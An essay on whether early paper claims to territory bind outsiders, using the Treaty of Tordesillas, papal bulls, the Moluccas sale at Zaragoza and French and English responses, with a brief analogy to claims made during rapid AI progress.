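# Do early claims to new territory bind others? Tordesillas, effective occupation and claims made with AI

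## What it means for a claim to hold

On 7 June 1494, fifteen months after Christopher Columbus returned from his first voyage across the Atlantic, envoys of Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain and King John II of Portugal signed the *Treaty of Tordesillas*. It divided all lands found or still to be found in the ocean along a north-south line. Neither side had a map of those lands, and Columbus thought he had reached the edge of Asia. The oldest known map of the Americas was drawn by the navigator Juan de la Cosa in 1500, according to the Museo Naval de Madrid's *Chart of Juan de la Cosa*.

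Most of the people with a stake in the Tordesillas line had no part in drawing it, including everyone who lived on the lands it divided and the other rulers of Europe, whose subjects could cross the same ocean. A paper claim is one that, like this one, rests on a declaration, grant or treaty rather than control on the ground. Whether paper claims bind anyone besides the people who make them is an old problem in international law, and the answer depends a good deal on what "bind" means.

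The problem has come back because of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that some chances to agree on sharing power exist only until it becomes clear who will come out ahead in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. If a rival can settle something early, those who wait may lose a say in it, but only if the rival's claim would hold once others can contest it.

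### Title, and the ways a state can get it

In a country with a land registry, a buyer can look up who owns a field, and the answer holds against almost everyone. There is no such registry for the territory of states. A government in a territorial dispute has to show only that its title is better than its opponent's, as McHugo (1998) explains in *How to Prove Title to Territory*. Title is the legal ground for a state's right to territory. Kohen and Hébié (2021), in *Territory, Acquisition*, note that lawyers also use the word for the proof of that right, which causes some confusion. The right itself is sovereignty, the exclusive right to govern a place. Sovereignty can be separate from ownership. For example, Ecuador owns a piece of land called Tiwinza, but Peru is sovereign over it (Kohen and Hébié, 2021).

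Title to territory is relative, so a weak claim can defeat a weaker one. For the same reason, a court's ruling between two states does not settle the rights of a third, a point Crawford (2019) makes in *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty*.

Textbooks usually list five ways of acquiring territory. Hernández, in *Territorial Change, Effects of*, takes them from the jurist Robert Jennings: occupation, prescription (long possession of what used to be somebody else's), cession by treaty, accretion (land added by a river or volcano) and conquest. Crawford thinks these labels make disputes harder to analyse, because tribunals weigh the whole conduct of both sides and seldom choose just one label. For early claims to distant places, it is more useful to order the methods roughly by how much they require of the claimant, from least to most.

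A ruler who claims land by grant has to do very little. In the fifteenth century, popes issued bulls, formal documents that in some cases awarded Christian rulers rights over non-Christian lands. Kohen and Hébié class these grants with later decisions by peace conferences and international organisations, as cases where a body with the power to dispose of a territory has done so. However, Benton and Straumann (2010) report in *Acquiring Empire by Law* that most modern scholars think papal grants could not create binding rules of international law, although the grants did strengthen rulers' claims in treaty negotiations. They also cite the legal scholar Brian Slattery, who holds that a papal grant took effect only when the ruler took actual possession, which would make it closer to permission to acquire the land than to a transfer of ownership.

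Discovery means reaching land first or, at a minimum, sighting it from a ship. Lawyers long believed that discovery alone gave full title in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Crawford disagrees, holding that even then a discoverer had to do something to appropriate the land. The usual modern view is that discovery gave at most an inchoate title, an incomplete right that lapses or gives way unless occupation follows within a reasonable time. The United States government does not accept that discovery gave even this. Crawford dislikes the term "inchoate title" because he thinks a state either has title, however weak, or lacks it, but older judgments use the term so often that it is hard to avoid.

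A symbolic act is a ceremony or declaration. In his *Letter to Santangel*, Columbus reported that he had taken possession of the islands "by proclamation made and with the royal standard unfurled", and that nobody had opposed him. Crawford sees "no magic" in such declarations. In remote and uninhabited places, a first decisive act may be enough. Elsewhere, a symbolic act is only one piece of evidence that a state meant to govern, and a rival who actually governs will normally defeat the claim. Columbus went a little beyond ceremony by leaving armed men and an unfinished fort at a settlement he named Navidad.

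A treaty can cede territory or partition it. In a cession, a state that holds land passes it to another, which gets only the rights the old holder had. In a partition like Tordesillas, two states agree who may take what before either has taken it. Each promises to keep out of the other's half, but neither has anything to hand over. The European powers that divided Africa into spheres of influence in the late nineteenth century made similar agreements. As McHugo describes it, the powers agreed not to interfere in each other's spheres, but each still had to acquire the land in its own by conquest or by treaties with local rulers.

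Effective occupation is control of territory shown by real acts of government, to the degree the place allows. Crawford's examples of the acts judges look for include holding inquests, regulating fishing, controlling immigration and sending naval patrols. The state does not have to fill the land with soldiers or settlers, and private settlers acting on their own account do not count unless their state adopts what they did. A remote, thinly populated place needs much less governing than a populous one, though McHugo warns that a neglected area can change character quickly if someone finds oil there.

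Strictly, only land under no state's authority is open to occupation. Colonial governments stretched that category to include many inhabited places. Crawford notes that the International Court of Justice held that Western Sahara did not belong in it when Spain colonised the area, because the inhabitants had their own chiefs and political organisation.

For most of recorded history, conquest gave good title once the fighting was over, but it no longer does. Crawford writes that modern law forbids conquest and treats a cession that one state forces on another as void. However, lawyers judge an old acquisition by the rules of its own time, so a valid border can still rest on a conquest from 1600.

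Rivals' responses to a claim can matter as much as the claimant's own acts. Acquiescence is silence or inaction by a state that had reason to protest, which a court then treats as acceptance. According to Kohen and Hébié, the silent state must have known, or should have known, of the other state's acts, and those acts must have called for a reply. The best-known example is the temple of Preah Vihear, on the border between Thailand (then Siam) and Cambodia. A Siamese prince visited the site, the local French representative received him with the French flag flying, and Siam did not complain. In 1962 the International Court of Justice treated that failure to react as tacit recognition that the temple was Cambodia's.

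Showing that a state accepted a claim by staying silent requires strong evidence, and a protest can be enough to defeat the argument. An excluded power, meaning a state able to act in the claimed area that was not a party to the grant or treaty, can therefore do much to protect its position by protesting in a letter. The silence that Columbus reported does not show that the islanders accepted his claim, because they heard a proclamation in a language they did not speak and could hardly have known what he was claiming.

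### Why a treaty binds only its parties

Two people cannot put a third in debt by agreeing that the third owes them money, and the same rule applies to states. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 is stricter about obligations, requiring that the parties intend to create one and that the outside state accept it expressly and in writing.

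The convention was adopted nearly five centuries after the Treaty of Tordesillas, but the principle comes from Roman law, and judges applied it long before 1969. In a Permanent Court of Arbitration award of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber decided whether the United States or the Netherlands was sovereign over Palmas, a small island south of the Philippines. The United States relied partly on an 1898 treaty with Spain, whose boundary lines enclosed the island. Huber answered that a treaty "cannot be interpreted as disposing of the rights of independent third Powers". Without such a rule, any two governments could sign away a third's property, and the third could prevent it only by force.

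Huber also considered the effect of silence in the same award. The United States had sent the Dutch government a copy of the 1898 treaty, and the Dutch had not objected to its lines. He held that a state cannot lose territory it governs merely by staying silent about treaties between other states. But he thought it conceivable that silence might have some bearing on an inchoate title with no display of authority behind it. So a state that already governs a place can safely ignore treaties that others sign about it, but a state with only a paper claim would be wiser to object.

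An outsider can still become bound by a treaty's rule if it consents or acquiesces. Under Article 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty rule can also come to bind outsiders through custom, which forms when states in general follow the rule in the belief that the law requires them to. All of these depend on how states behave after the signing. The text the two crowns agreed at Tordesillas could not have produced that behaviour by itself, and its promises bind only the crowns and their successors.

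### Four senses in which a claim may stick

People who ask whether an early claim "stuck" may have any of four things in mind:

- Its signatories keep it. Two states divide an area and neither crosses the line.
- Outsiders obey it. States that signed nothing stay out too, because they accept that the claim is good.
- It shapes later bargaining or law even though outsiders reject it. A rival moves in regardless, but ends up paying the claimant for peace, or a later border follows the old line.
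- Its maker enforces it. Ships or soldiers keep rivals out, whatever the rivals think of the claim's merits.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. A claims an island, and C signs a treaty agreeing that the island is A's. A never sends anyone there. C has no use for the island and ignores it. B, which has signed nothing, lands settlers, appoints a magistrate and starts collecting taxes.

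After a hundred years, neither signatory has broken the treaty. This is almost no evidence that the treaty is strong, because C would have stayed away without it. The one outsider that wanted the island did not obey the treaty. If C had not signed, it would still have stayed away, and a careless historian might then have counted it among the outsiders that respected A's claim.

Suppose next that A protests every few years. The settlers stay, but the protests make it hard for B to argue that A acquiesced. When B wants a trade agreement, A can ask for fishing rights in return for dropping the matter. If B agrees, it has made a concession because of a treaty it never accepted. Or suppose that A builds a navy and removes the settlers. A's claim now holds by enforcement, though B accepts it no more than before. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed, since A might have sent the same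 navy without it. If A and B went to court instead, the court would probably give more weight to B's magistrate than to A's treaty, though the judgment would not bind C.

These outcomes differ greatly for a latecomer deciding whether to hurry. A promise that two other states keep between themselves does not shut it out. Enforcement can shut it out completely, and so can its own decision to obey the claim. Where the old claim affects only the bargaining, the latecomer gets in but has to concede something, and it needs to find out how much. Timing also makes it harder to tell whether a claim holds, because rivals who leave it alone for thirty years may respect it or may still be building the ships they need to challenge it.

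### What different kinds of evidence can show

Treaty texts and diplomatic letters are the best record of who promised what and who objected, but they are poor guides to motive. A king whose merchants wanted to trade in a closed sea had reason to call the closure invalid whether or not he believed it was, so it helps to check the letters against where the ships went.

Legal writings and rules show which grounds for a claim governments would accept in argument, and when those grounds changed. They are weaker evidence of conduct, because a government can recite a rule for decades and then break it when enough is at stake. Court judgments come closest to a direct test of an early claim against later possession, because the judge must choose between them. But states generally go to court only when both agree to, so the cases are disproportionately about islets and stretches of border that neither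 would fight a war over.

Researchers using models and experiments can hold the parties' strength constant and vary only who got there first, which is impossible with historical cases. But the players are simplified and usually have little at stake, so applying the results to governments takes a further argument. Nobody has settled Antarctica, satellite orbits, the deep seabed or the Moon in the ordinary sense, so claims to them are still wholly or mostly on paper. Anyone can watch how rivals respond to these claims, though most of the contests are unfinished.

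The historical evidence applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on enforcement, because Spain and Portugal had too few ships to police an ocean, while a state or company far ahead in AI might not face a similar shortage.

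## The papal grants and the treaty between Spain and Portugal

By the time Columbus sailed, Portugal and Castile had been quarrelling over the Atlantic for about a century and a half. Castile, the larger of Ferdinand and Isabella's kingdoms, had sent him. The quarrel began with the Canary Islands, and popes intervened several times without ending it. According to Davenport (1917), in *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States*, their bulls on the Canaries favoured sometimes one kingdom and sometimes the other.

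### What the popes gave

Guinea, as Europeans called the West African coast, offered more money. Portuguese captains brought the first slaves and gold dust home from beyond Cape Bojador, on the edge of the Sahara, in 1441, and the trade grew fast. Castile also claimed Guinea, arguing that the Visigothic kings, whom its rulers counted as ancestors, had once possessed that part of Africa. In 1454 a Portuguese captain seized a Spanish trading ship within a league of Cadiz as it returned from Guinea, and Castile's ambassadors threatened war. The king of Castile then died, and his successor was weak and wanted to marry the sister of Afonso V of Portugal. Davenport thinks Afonso saw his chance to have Rome settle the matter.

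A pope had some standing to settle a dispute between kings, since he could act as arbitrator and excommunicate a king who ignored him. Popes had also long regulated Christians' dealings with non-Christians, including which goods merchants could sell to Muslims. On 8 January 1455 Nicholas V issued the bull *Romanus Pontifex*, which awarded King Afonso V of Portugal, his successors and his uncle Prince Henry the African coast from Cape Bojador south through Guinea and beyond, along with whatever else Portugal took from non-Christians. They could make laws there, collect tribute and license traders. Any other Catholic who traded there or entered those seas without their licence faced excommunication.

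Castile went on claiming Guinea for twenty-four years after the papal grant. It gave up the claim in 1479, in the treaty of Alcáçovas, after a war over the Castilian throne in which a Portuguese fleet had beaten a Castilian one off the Guinea coast. Castile agreed to leave Portugal in peace in Guinea, the Azores, Madeira and the Cape Verde Islands, including any trade and land in Guinea that Portugal had yet to acquire. In return, Portugal accepted that the Canaries were Castile's. Pope Sixtus IV confirmed the arrangement in 1481, but the defeat at sea and a fair exchange had done more to make Castile give up Guinea than the earlier papal grant.

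Castile then kept the bargain. Before Columbus left in 1492, Ferdinand and Isabella forbade him in writing to go to Elmina, Portugal's trading post on the Gold Coast. It is hard to know how much the treaty influenced them, because the fort Portugal had built at Elmina ten years earlier may also have deterred them.

On his way home in March 1493, Columbus landed in Portugal and met King John II, who told him that the new lands were Portuguese under the Treaty of Alcáçovas. Ferdinand and Isabella turned to Pope Alexander VI, a Spaniard. In bulls dated 3 and 4 May, of which *Inter caetera* is the best known, Alexander gave Castile the sole right to acquire land, trade or sail west of a north-south line. He excepted any land there that another Christian ruler had actually possessed before Christmas 1492. The line was to run a hundred leagues west of "any" of the Azores or Cape Verde Islands.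 This wording was careless and left the line's position unclear, because the westernmost of the Azores lies nearly six degrees further west than the westernmost Cape Verde island.

In September the pope issued the bull *Dudum siquidem*, which also gave Castile any lands in Indian waters that Castilians reached by sailing west. It revoked the earlier grants to Portugal so far as they could be read as giving Portugal the Indies alone. After thirty-eight years, Portugal lost part of its papal monopoly because a different king had asked a different pope. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria later denied that popes had the power to give lands away. Portugal's experience suggests a more practical objection, that a grant lasted only as long as the pope in office was willing to uphold it.

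John II negotiated directly with Ferdinand and Isabella instead of arguing at length with Rome. Thirteen months after the pope drew his line, they moved it 270 leagues further west.

### The terms of Tordesillas

The main clause of the 1494 treaty sets a straight line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Lands east of it would belong to Portugal for ever, and lands west of it to Castile. Levesque (1992), in *The History of Micronesia*, prints an English text and points out that the negotiators did not specify which of the islands to measure from. They did not define the league either.

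Each crown promised to send no ships into the other's half to explore, trade or conquer. If its ships found land there anyway, it had to hand the land over at once, which removed the reward for getting there first.

Castile's ships had to cross Portugal's half of the ocean to reach their own. Portugal agreed to let them through at any time, provided they took the direct route and kept nothing they found on the way. Columbus was away on his second voyage and might already have found something, so the envoys made a temporary rule for any discovery by Spanish ships up to 20 June, thirteen days after the signing. Portugal would have anything found within the first 250 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, and Castile would keep anything found in the remaining 120 leagues before the line.

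To locate the line, the treaty required the two crowns to send two or four ships to Grand Canary within ten months, with equal numbers of pilots, astronomers and sailors from each side, and some of each side's men aboard the other's ships. The men would sail to the Cape Verde Islands and then 370 leagues due west, measuring the distance by whatever method they could agree on. They would then sign a document that fixed the line permanently. If the line crossed land, they would put up a tower where it met the coast and a row of marks inland.

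The voyage never took place. In May 1495, a month after the deadline, Ferdinand and Isabella signed a new agreement that postponed it because the ships would achieve nothing until land had been found. Under the agreement, experts would meet on the Portuguese border in September to choose a method, and mapmakers in both kingdoms would mark the line on their charts. Davenport reports that the crowns did not carry out its main parts either, and that apparently neither king planned an expedition to fix the line until 1512. Levesque doubts that the original voyage could have succeeded, because nobody yet knew how to determine longitude at sea.

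The signatories also asked the pope to approve the treaty and to censure anyone who broke it, according to the abridged text in University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494*. No pope did so for twelve years. Davenport suggests that King Manuel of Portugal finally asked because his captains had by then found land on what they took to be his side, which made the line more valuable to him. On 24 January 1506 Julius II told two churchmen to confirm the treaty, while admitting to "not having certain knowledge" of it. Both men were Portuguese, and one of them, the Archbishop of Braga, had just led Manuel's embassy to Rome. Whereas a pope had been the source of Portugal's right in 1455, Julius was confirming an agreement that two kings had already made, at the request of one of them.

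### Where the line ran

Converting 370 leagues into a longitude requires a starting island and the length of a league. Carlos Madrid writes in *Treaty of Tordesillas* that the Castilians argued for the Castilian league of 4.18 kilometres. The two crowns later used a much longer league in their treaty of 1529, with 17.5 leagues to a degree at the equator. A degree there is about 111.3 kilometres, so this league was about 6.36 kilometres.

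The Cape Verde Islands lie at about 17° north, where a degree of longitude is roughly 106.5 kilometres. With the short league, 370 leagues make 1,547 kilometres, or 14.5 degrees. With the long one they make 2,354 kilometres, or 22.1 degrees. The westernmost island, Santo Antão, reaches to about 25.4° west of Greenwich, and the eastern edge of Boa Vista, the easternmost, is at about 22.7° west. Adding the distances gives four possible lines:

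| Length of league | Measured from Santo Antão | Measured from Boa Vista |
|---|---|---|
| 4.18 km | 39.9° W | 37.2° W |
| 6.36 km | 47.5° W | 44.8° W |

The outer two are 10.3 degrees apart, which is more than 1,100 kilometres at the equator. Levesque's own estimate is between 44° and 48° west, depending on which island the distance is measured from. From Santo Antão it is 47°, which fits the long league. Jaime Ferrer, an expert who advised the Spanish crown, thought 370 leagues came to 18 degrees. Measured from Santo Antão, that would put the line at 43.4° west, in the middle of the range.

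The eastern tip of Brazil, at 34.8° west, is in Portugal's half under all four versions. Almost everywhere else, the result depends on the length of the league and the starting island. The stretch of coast where the Portuguese first landed in 1500, near 39° west, is Castilian if the short league is measured from Boa Vista. Rio de Janeiro, at about 43° west, is Portuguese with the long league and Castilian with the short one. São Paulo, at 46.6° west, could fall in either empire even with the long league, depending on the starting island.

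Vagueness like this is not necessarily a defect when two parties sign a treaty. Spain and Portugal could each believe they had got what they wanted, and in 1494 neither had anything to lose by being wrong. The vagueness would cause trouble when one of them found something valuable near the line.

### Brazil after 1500

Early in 1500 the Spanish captain Vicente Yáñez Pinzón reached the coast of Brazil and took formal possession of it for Castile, and another Spaniard, Diego de Lepe, soon did the same. Nearly three months after Pinzón, Pedro Álvares Cabral landed near 16° south with a Portuguese fleet on its way to India. Castile would have had the better claim if first discovery and ceremony had decided the matter, but it left the eastern coast to Portugal.

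This is some of the best evidence that the treaty altered what a signatory did. Spaniards had arrived first and performed the ritual, yet their crown did not settle Brazil. But the concession was easy for Castile, which was busy in the Caribbean and knew of no gold or silver in Brazil in 1500. Nor was the transfer amicable, since Davenport also says that the discovery complicated relations between the two countries and made their rivalry intense.

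A clearer case of restraint came in 1506. Castile planned to send Pinzón to look for a western passage to the Spice Islands, but postponed the expedition in response to a protest from the king of Portugal.

Portugal interpreted the line in its own favour when it could. In 1500 and 1501 Gaspar Corte-Real visited lands far to the north, and the Cantino map of 1502 places them east of the line, on Portugal's side. The map is based on Portuguese information and is the oldest surviving one to show the line. Portugal also claimed Newfoundland, although all of it lies west of 52° W and so falls in Castile's half under any of the four versions above.

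### The Moluccas and the talks of 1524

The treaty set only one line, in the Atlantic, and made no provision for the far side of the world. If Portugal sailed east and Castile sailed west, they would eventually meet, so it mattered whether the line continued around the globe. Pope Leo X apparently thought it did not. In 1514, soon after a lavish Portuguese embassy visited him, he granted Portugal whatever it took from non-Christians in any region, even an unknown one. On that view, Portugal could keep going east past the halfway point. But both governments came to argue as though the line circled the globe.

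Spain and Portugal met in the Moluccas, small islands in what is now eastern Indonesia and then the world's only source of cloves. The Portuguese got there in late 1511 or early 1512. Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese captain who had served in Asia and felt badly treated by his king, went over to Spain in 1518 and persuaded King Charles, soon to be Emperor Charles V, that the islands were on Spain's side of the line. Charles assured Portugal that his commanders had orders to respect the line. Portugal tried to stop Magellan's expedition and failed.

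The Spanish ships reached the Moluccas in November 1521, and the local rulers made treaties with the Spaniards and declared themselves vassals of Spain. The Portuguese wrecked the trading post the Spaniards were setting up and seized one of their ships. The *Victoria*, the only ship to complete the voyage round the world, stopped at the Cape Verde Islands on its way home. The Portuguese there detained several of its crew, and the king of Portugal sent four ships after the rest, but the *Victoria* escaped with a very valuable cargo.

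Charles then argued that even if Portuguese ships had seen the islands first, they had not "found" them because they had not taken possession, whereas the local rulers acknowledged him as their lord. The Portuguese answered that they had found the islands, so even if these were in Spain's half, Spain had to ask for them under the clause on handing over discoveries. Both sides accepted the principle of the division but disagreed about which half the islands were in and who had to ask for them.

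In February 1524 Spain and Portugal agreed at Vitoria, in northern Spain, that each would name three astronomers, three pilots and three lawyers to settle the matter by the end of May, and that neither would send a trading fleet in the meantime. The experts met from 11 April on the border between Badajoz in Spain and Elvas in Portugal. *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803*, a collection of documents edited by Blair and Robertson, lists opinions from Columbus's son Hernando and the explorer Sebastian Cabot among the records.

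The lawyers made no progress because neither side would act as plaintiff, which would have meant conceding that the other side was in possession. The astronomers could not agree on the length of a degree. The two delegations' maps differed by 46 degrees, about an eighth of the way around the world, in the distance they showed from the eastern Cape Verde Islands to the Moluccas. At the end of May the Spanish delegates voted to stop.

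They also disagreed at Badajoz about which island to measure from. The Portuguese insisted on the easternmost islands and the Spaniards on the westernmost, a reversal of their earlier positions. In 1494 Portugal had wanted the line as far west as possible, but if the line ran right around the globe, every degree it moved west in the Atlantic took a degree off Portugal's half in Asia. Levesque thinks the Portuguese had not noticed this when they asked for the line to be moved.

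Modern longitudes put the Moluccas on Portugal's side of the line, though nobody in 1524 could show this. The line continues in Asia 180 degrees from its position in the Atlantic, so the four Atlantic lines above correspond to lines in Asia between 132.5° and 142.8° east. The Moluccas are at about 127° east, at least five degrees inside Portugal's side, whichever league and island are used to draw the line.

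### The sale at Zaragoza

Negotiations continued for five more years. Portugal protested when Charles sent another fleet to the islands in July 1525 without answering the Portuguese ambassador, and Charles explained that he had been very busy and had forgotten to reply. Portugal proposed that neither side send ships until the case was over, but Charles replied that this would be unjust and unequal.

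Charles always needed money for his European wars, according to Princeton University Library's *Explorers*, and he had married the sister of John III of Portugal in 1526. At Zaragoza, on 22 April 1529, his representatives ended the dispute by selling Portugal all the rights he had or might have in the Moluccas for 350,000 gold ducats, payable in instalments within the year. He could cancel the sale at any time by returning the whole sum. The Cortes of Castile, the assembly in which its towns had a voice, had petitioned him not to give the islands up, but lawyers on his council advised that he did not need the towns' consent. In 1548 the Cortes was still asking him to buy the islands back.

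Having learned from Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal set the new line 17 degrees, or 297.5 leagues, east of the Moluccas, rather than counting from an island on the other side of the world. They also agreed to mark the islands and the line on two identical charts, sealed by both kings. For the purposes of the contract, the Moluccas would be wherever the charts put them, even if the charts were wrong, so the deal could work without any measurements.

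The two crowns left a way to settle who had been right. Portugal could ask for a new panel of astronomers and pilots at any time. If the panel found for Spain, Spain had to repay the price before it could use the ruling. If it found for Portugal, Spain had to repay the price within four years. The islands were in fact on Portugal's side, so Portugal had paid for something it already owned under the treaty, but no one could then prove that a refund was due.

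The price is therefore an odd but useful measure of what Spain's claim was worth. Spain had no secure hold on the islands, where Portugal had a fortress by 1529, and Spain's legal claim was mistaken, yet Portugal paid it 350,000 ducats. Part of this was for the nuisance value of Spanish fleets, and part may have been a favour between the two kings, who were brothers-in-law. Even so, a claim based on an unmeasured line was worth a large sum to Portugal, the only other party that had accepted the line. Portugal could hardly dismiss Spain's argument altogether, because it relied on the same treaty for Brazil.

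The pope's role had shrunk again. In an unratified version drawn up five days before the final treaty, the two crowns promised to ask him to confirm the agreement and excommunicate anyone who broke it. But the agreement would stand even if he refused, and neither king would use a release from his oath that he had not requested.

### Spain in the Philippines

The new line ran at about 144° east in modern terms. The Philippines, between 117° and 127° east, were well inside the area that Spain had just promised to leave alone. If Spain sent ships there, it would lose the right to buy the Moluccas back, and the sale would become permanent.

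In 1542 and 1543 Ruy López de Villalobos led a Spanish expedition from Mexico to colonise the Philippines. The Portuguese governor of the Moluccas protested, citing the treaty, and told him to leave. The attempt failed. In 1565 Miguel López de Legazpi tried again and stayed, and a Portuguese protest in 1568 had no effect. Spain had broken the agreement, but the only penalty was the loss of an option it had never used. Protests without ships to back them did not remove a colony, but they preserved an argument that Portugal would use nearly two centuries later.

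In 1580 Philip II of Spain took the Portuguese crown as well, and the dispute went quiet. One king now ruled both halves.

### How the border moved in Brazil

Across the Atlantic the Portuguese were doing the same thing on a much larger scale. During the union of the crowns, which lasted until 1640, the king of Spain also ruled Portugal and had little reason to police a line between his own subjects. In 1616 Portuguese soldiers founded Belém, near the mouth of the Amazon, at 48.5° west, which is past the most westerly version of the Tordesillas line. Armed parties from São Paulo, known as *bandeirantes*, went far inland to capture indigenous people as slaves and later to look for gold.

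Portuguese expansion continued after the crowns separated. In 1680 the Portuguese founded Colônia do Sacramento on the north bank of the Río de la Plata, across the water from Buenos Aires. In 1719 gold-seekers founded Cuiabá at 56° west, in the middle of the continent. By then Portuguese missions, forts and mining camps extended so far beyond any plausible measurement of 370 leagues that better astronomy would only have confirmed that Portugal had crossed the treaty line.

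Spain and Portugal signed the treaty of Madrid on 13 January 1750. According to Davenport's summary, its opening articles annulled the lines of Alexander VI, Tordesillas and Zaragoza, left Spain the Philippines for good, and ended any right of Portugal to recover the price it had paid in 1529. The negotiators instead adopted *uti possidetis*, Latin for "as you possess". The phrase comes from Roman law, where a judge used it to leave disputed property with its current holder until the case was over. Under the treaty, each crown would permanently keep what its people held, apart from some agreed exchanges, with rivers and mountains as the border where possible. On the Amazon this took Portuguese territory to about 70° west, more than 22 degrees beyond the most generous reading of Tordesillas.

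The old treaties still mattered in the bargaining. Spain could complain that Portugal had overrun its half of South America. Portugal could reply, in an argument Davenport quotes from the preamble of the 1750 treaty, that Zaragoza entitled it to the return of everything Spain had occupied west of that line, or to an equivalent. On paper, each side had a good claim to land the other held, so the easiest settlement was to cancel both claims. If Portugal had stopped protesting about the Philippines in 1543, it would have had less to offer in exchange for Brazil.

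The 1750 treaty also transferred some land away from the crown that possessed it. Portugal agreed to give Colônia do Sacramento to Spain in return for the land of seven Jesuit missions east of the Uruguay River, where about thirty thousand Guaraní lived. The treaty required the Guaraní to leave, but they fought, and combined Spanish and Portuguese troops defeated them in 1756. The exchange went so badly that the crowns annulled the whole treaty in 1761, which formally restored the older agreements.

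Hardly anyone moved back east as a result. Under the Treaty of San Ildefonso in 1777, Spain got both Sacramento and the missions, but most of the inland border followed the 1750 line. Irregular forces from Brazil seized the missions in 1801, and Portugal never returned them.

### Did the treaty keep the peace?

Carlos Madrid says the Treaty of Tordesillas was in effect for almost three hundred years, excluding the union of the crowns. That is formally correct but a poor measure of the treaty's success, because for at least the last century of that period Portuguese subjects were living and collecting taxes hundreds of kilometres beyond the line.

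A better argument for the treaty is that it made disputes between the two crowns easier to settle. Castile and Portugal had fought in the 1470s, partly at sea off Guinea. After 1479 they did not go to war again for a hundred years, although both built overseas empires in that time and Spanish and Portuguese crews clashed in the Moluccas. When Philip II did invade Portugal in 1580, it was to take the throne, not because of the line. Over the same hundred years the crowns repeatedly met disputes with an embassy, a panel of experts or a payment, and the treaty gave them something definite to argue about. Two rivals who agree that there is a line, and disagree only about where it is, can compromise on its position or pay each other to give up a claim more easily than rivals who each claim everything.

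Spain and Portugal also had other reasons to avoid conflict. Their royal families often intermarried. Their main routes ran in opposite directions, Portugal's around Africa and Spain's to the Caribbean, and for decades each was fully occupied on its own side.

The most informative cases are those where one signatory wanted something in the other's half. Castile gave way over Brazil in 1500 and over Pinzón's voyage in 1506. It sent Magellan in 1519 but claimed he was staying within the line, and it eventually accepted money to withdraw. Spain broke the agreement in the Philippines, and Portugal broke it in the interior of Brazil. The signatories seem to have held back mostly where the wronged party was watching and could respond, or where the territory seemed to be worth little. They did not hold back where settlers could establish themselves before anyone came to stop them. On this record,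 the treaty kept the peace to some extent, but settlement still moved the border. The two may be connected, since the peace lasted partly because neither crown was willing to fight for every degree of longitude it was owed.

The treaty texts alone are misleading. A reader who had only the agreements of 1494 and 1495 would suppose, wrongly, that a joint fleet had sailed and found the line. The preambles of both Tordesillas and Zaragoza mention the love and family ties between the rulers but not Charles's debts. The texts also don't record what the rulers of the Moluccas thought when Charles, to whom they had pledged themselves in 1521, sold his rights over them in 1529. No document can show what Castile and Portugal would have done without a treaty.

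French attacks gave Spain and Portugal another motive for keeping the bargain. In 1552, with a new war between Charles and France about to begin, they agreed to protect their fleets returning from the Indies, because French privateers were doing heavy damage to both countries' ships. By then each crown had more to fear at sea from the French, who had never accepted the division, than from the other.

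## How the powers and peoples left out responded

England was the first to put its refusal in writing. In March 1496, less than two years after Tordesillas, Henry VII gave the Venetian navigator John Cabot a patent, or royal licence, to sail east, west and north under the English flag. It allowed Cabot to take possession, for the king, of any land that no Christian had yet known. The patent left out the south, where Spain and Portugal were active. Henry would leave alone the lands other Christian rulers had already found, but he did not accept that two of them could reserve lands no Christian had found yet. Later that month Ferdinand and Isabella told their ambassador in London to warn Henry that such voyages would injure their rights and Portugal's. Cabot sailed anyway and reached North America in 1497.

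England made little of this for two generations. Then, as Rowse explains in *The Elizabethans And America*, the landing became useful in argument. Columbus had still been among the islands in 1497, so if discovery gave title, the mainland was English. It was a fair debating point, but it relied on the same kind of claim that the English were rejecting when Spain made it.

### France and Adam's will

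French captains crossed the ocean in much larger numbers. According to Davenport, they were trading regularly in Brazil before 1515 and had reached Sumatra by 1529. In 1523 and 1525, the Cortes of Castile complained about their attacks on shipping.

In 1524 Giovanni da Verrazzano, a Florentine sailing for Francis I of France, followed the North American coast northwards from the Carolinas, looking for a passage to Asia. Spain does not seem to have protested, which could look like acquiescence. Some historians have written that the Spanish knew about the voyage. *Diplomacy and the Papal Donation 1493-1585* (1973) traces that claim through a chain of citations to an 1869 book and finds no document behind it. This leaves a simple explanation for Spain's silence, which is that nobody there had heard of the voyage.

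Spain heard about Jacques Cartier, who explored the Gulf of St Lawrence in 1534, wintered near what is now Quebec on a second voyage in 1535–36, and went back in 1541 to found a colony. The Council of the Indies, which governed Spain's American possessions, sent a spy to France to find out how many ships he had and where they were going. Charles V sent a caravel towards Newfoundland and asked the king of Portugal to help him keep the French out, without success.

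When Charles's diplomats complained, Francis is supposed to have replied that the sun shone on him as it did on others, and that he would like to see the clause in Adam's will that shut him out of the world. The remarks come from a letter that the Cardinal of Toledo wrote to Charles on 27 January 1541. According to *Diplomacy and the Papal Donation 1493-1585*, the cardinal apparently got them from the emperor's minister Francisco de los Cobos, who got them from informants at the French court. The joke may well be Francis's, but nobody can vouch for the wording, though books often print it as a quotation.

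Francis's policy was less defiant than his joke. In 1536 he signed a treaty with Portugal at Lyons that let French captains bring captured ships into Portuguese harbours, including those of the Azores, where Spain's treasure fleets called on their way home. Portugal hoped that in return he would keep his subjects away from Brazil. It was also paying a pension to the French admiral, Philippe de Chabot. In 1537, 1538 and 1539 Francis forbade his subjects to sail to Brazil, Guinea or other lands the Portuguese had discovered. In 1540 Chabot's dealings were exposed, Francis lifted the ban, and French crews immediately prepared to sail.

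For about three years, an excluded power officially stayed out of Portugal's half in return for a bribe and the use of harbours. The deal also harmed Spain, because Portugal, its partner in the division, had made Spanish ships easier to rob.

France came closest to accepting the division in writing in September 1544, in a separate article signed alongside the peace of Crépy. French negotiators promised that their king and his successors would leave Spain and Portugal in peace throughout the Indies, "discovered and to be discovered", and would attempt nothing there. France kept only the right to go there and trade. Cartier's Canadian gold and diamonds had proved worthless, which probably made the promise easier to give.

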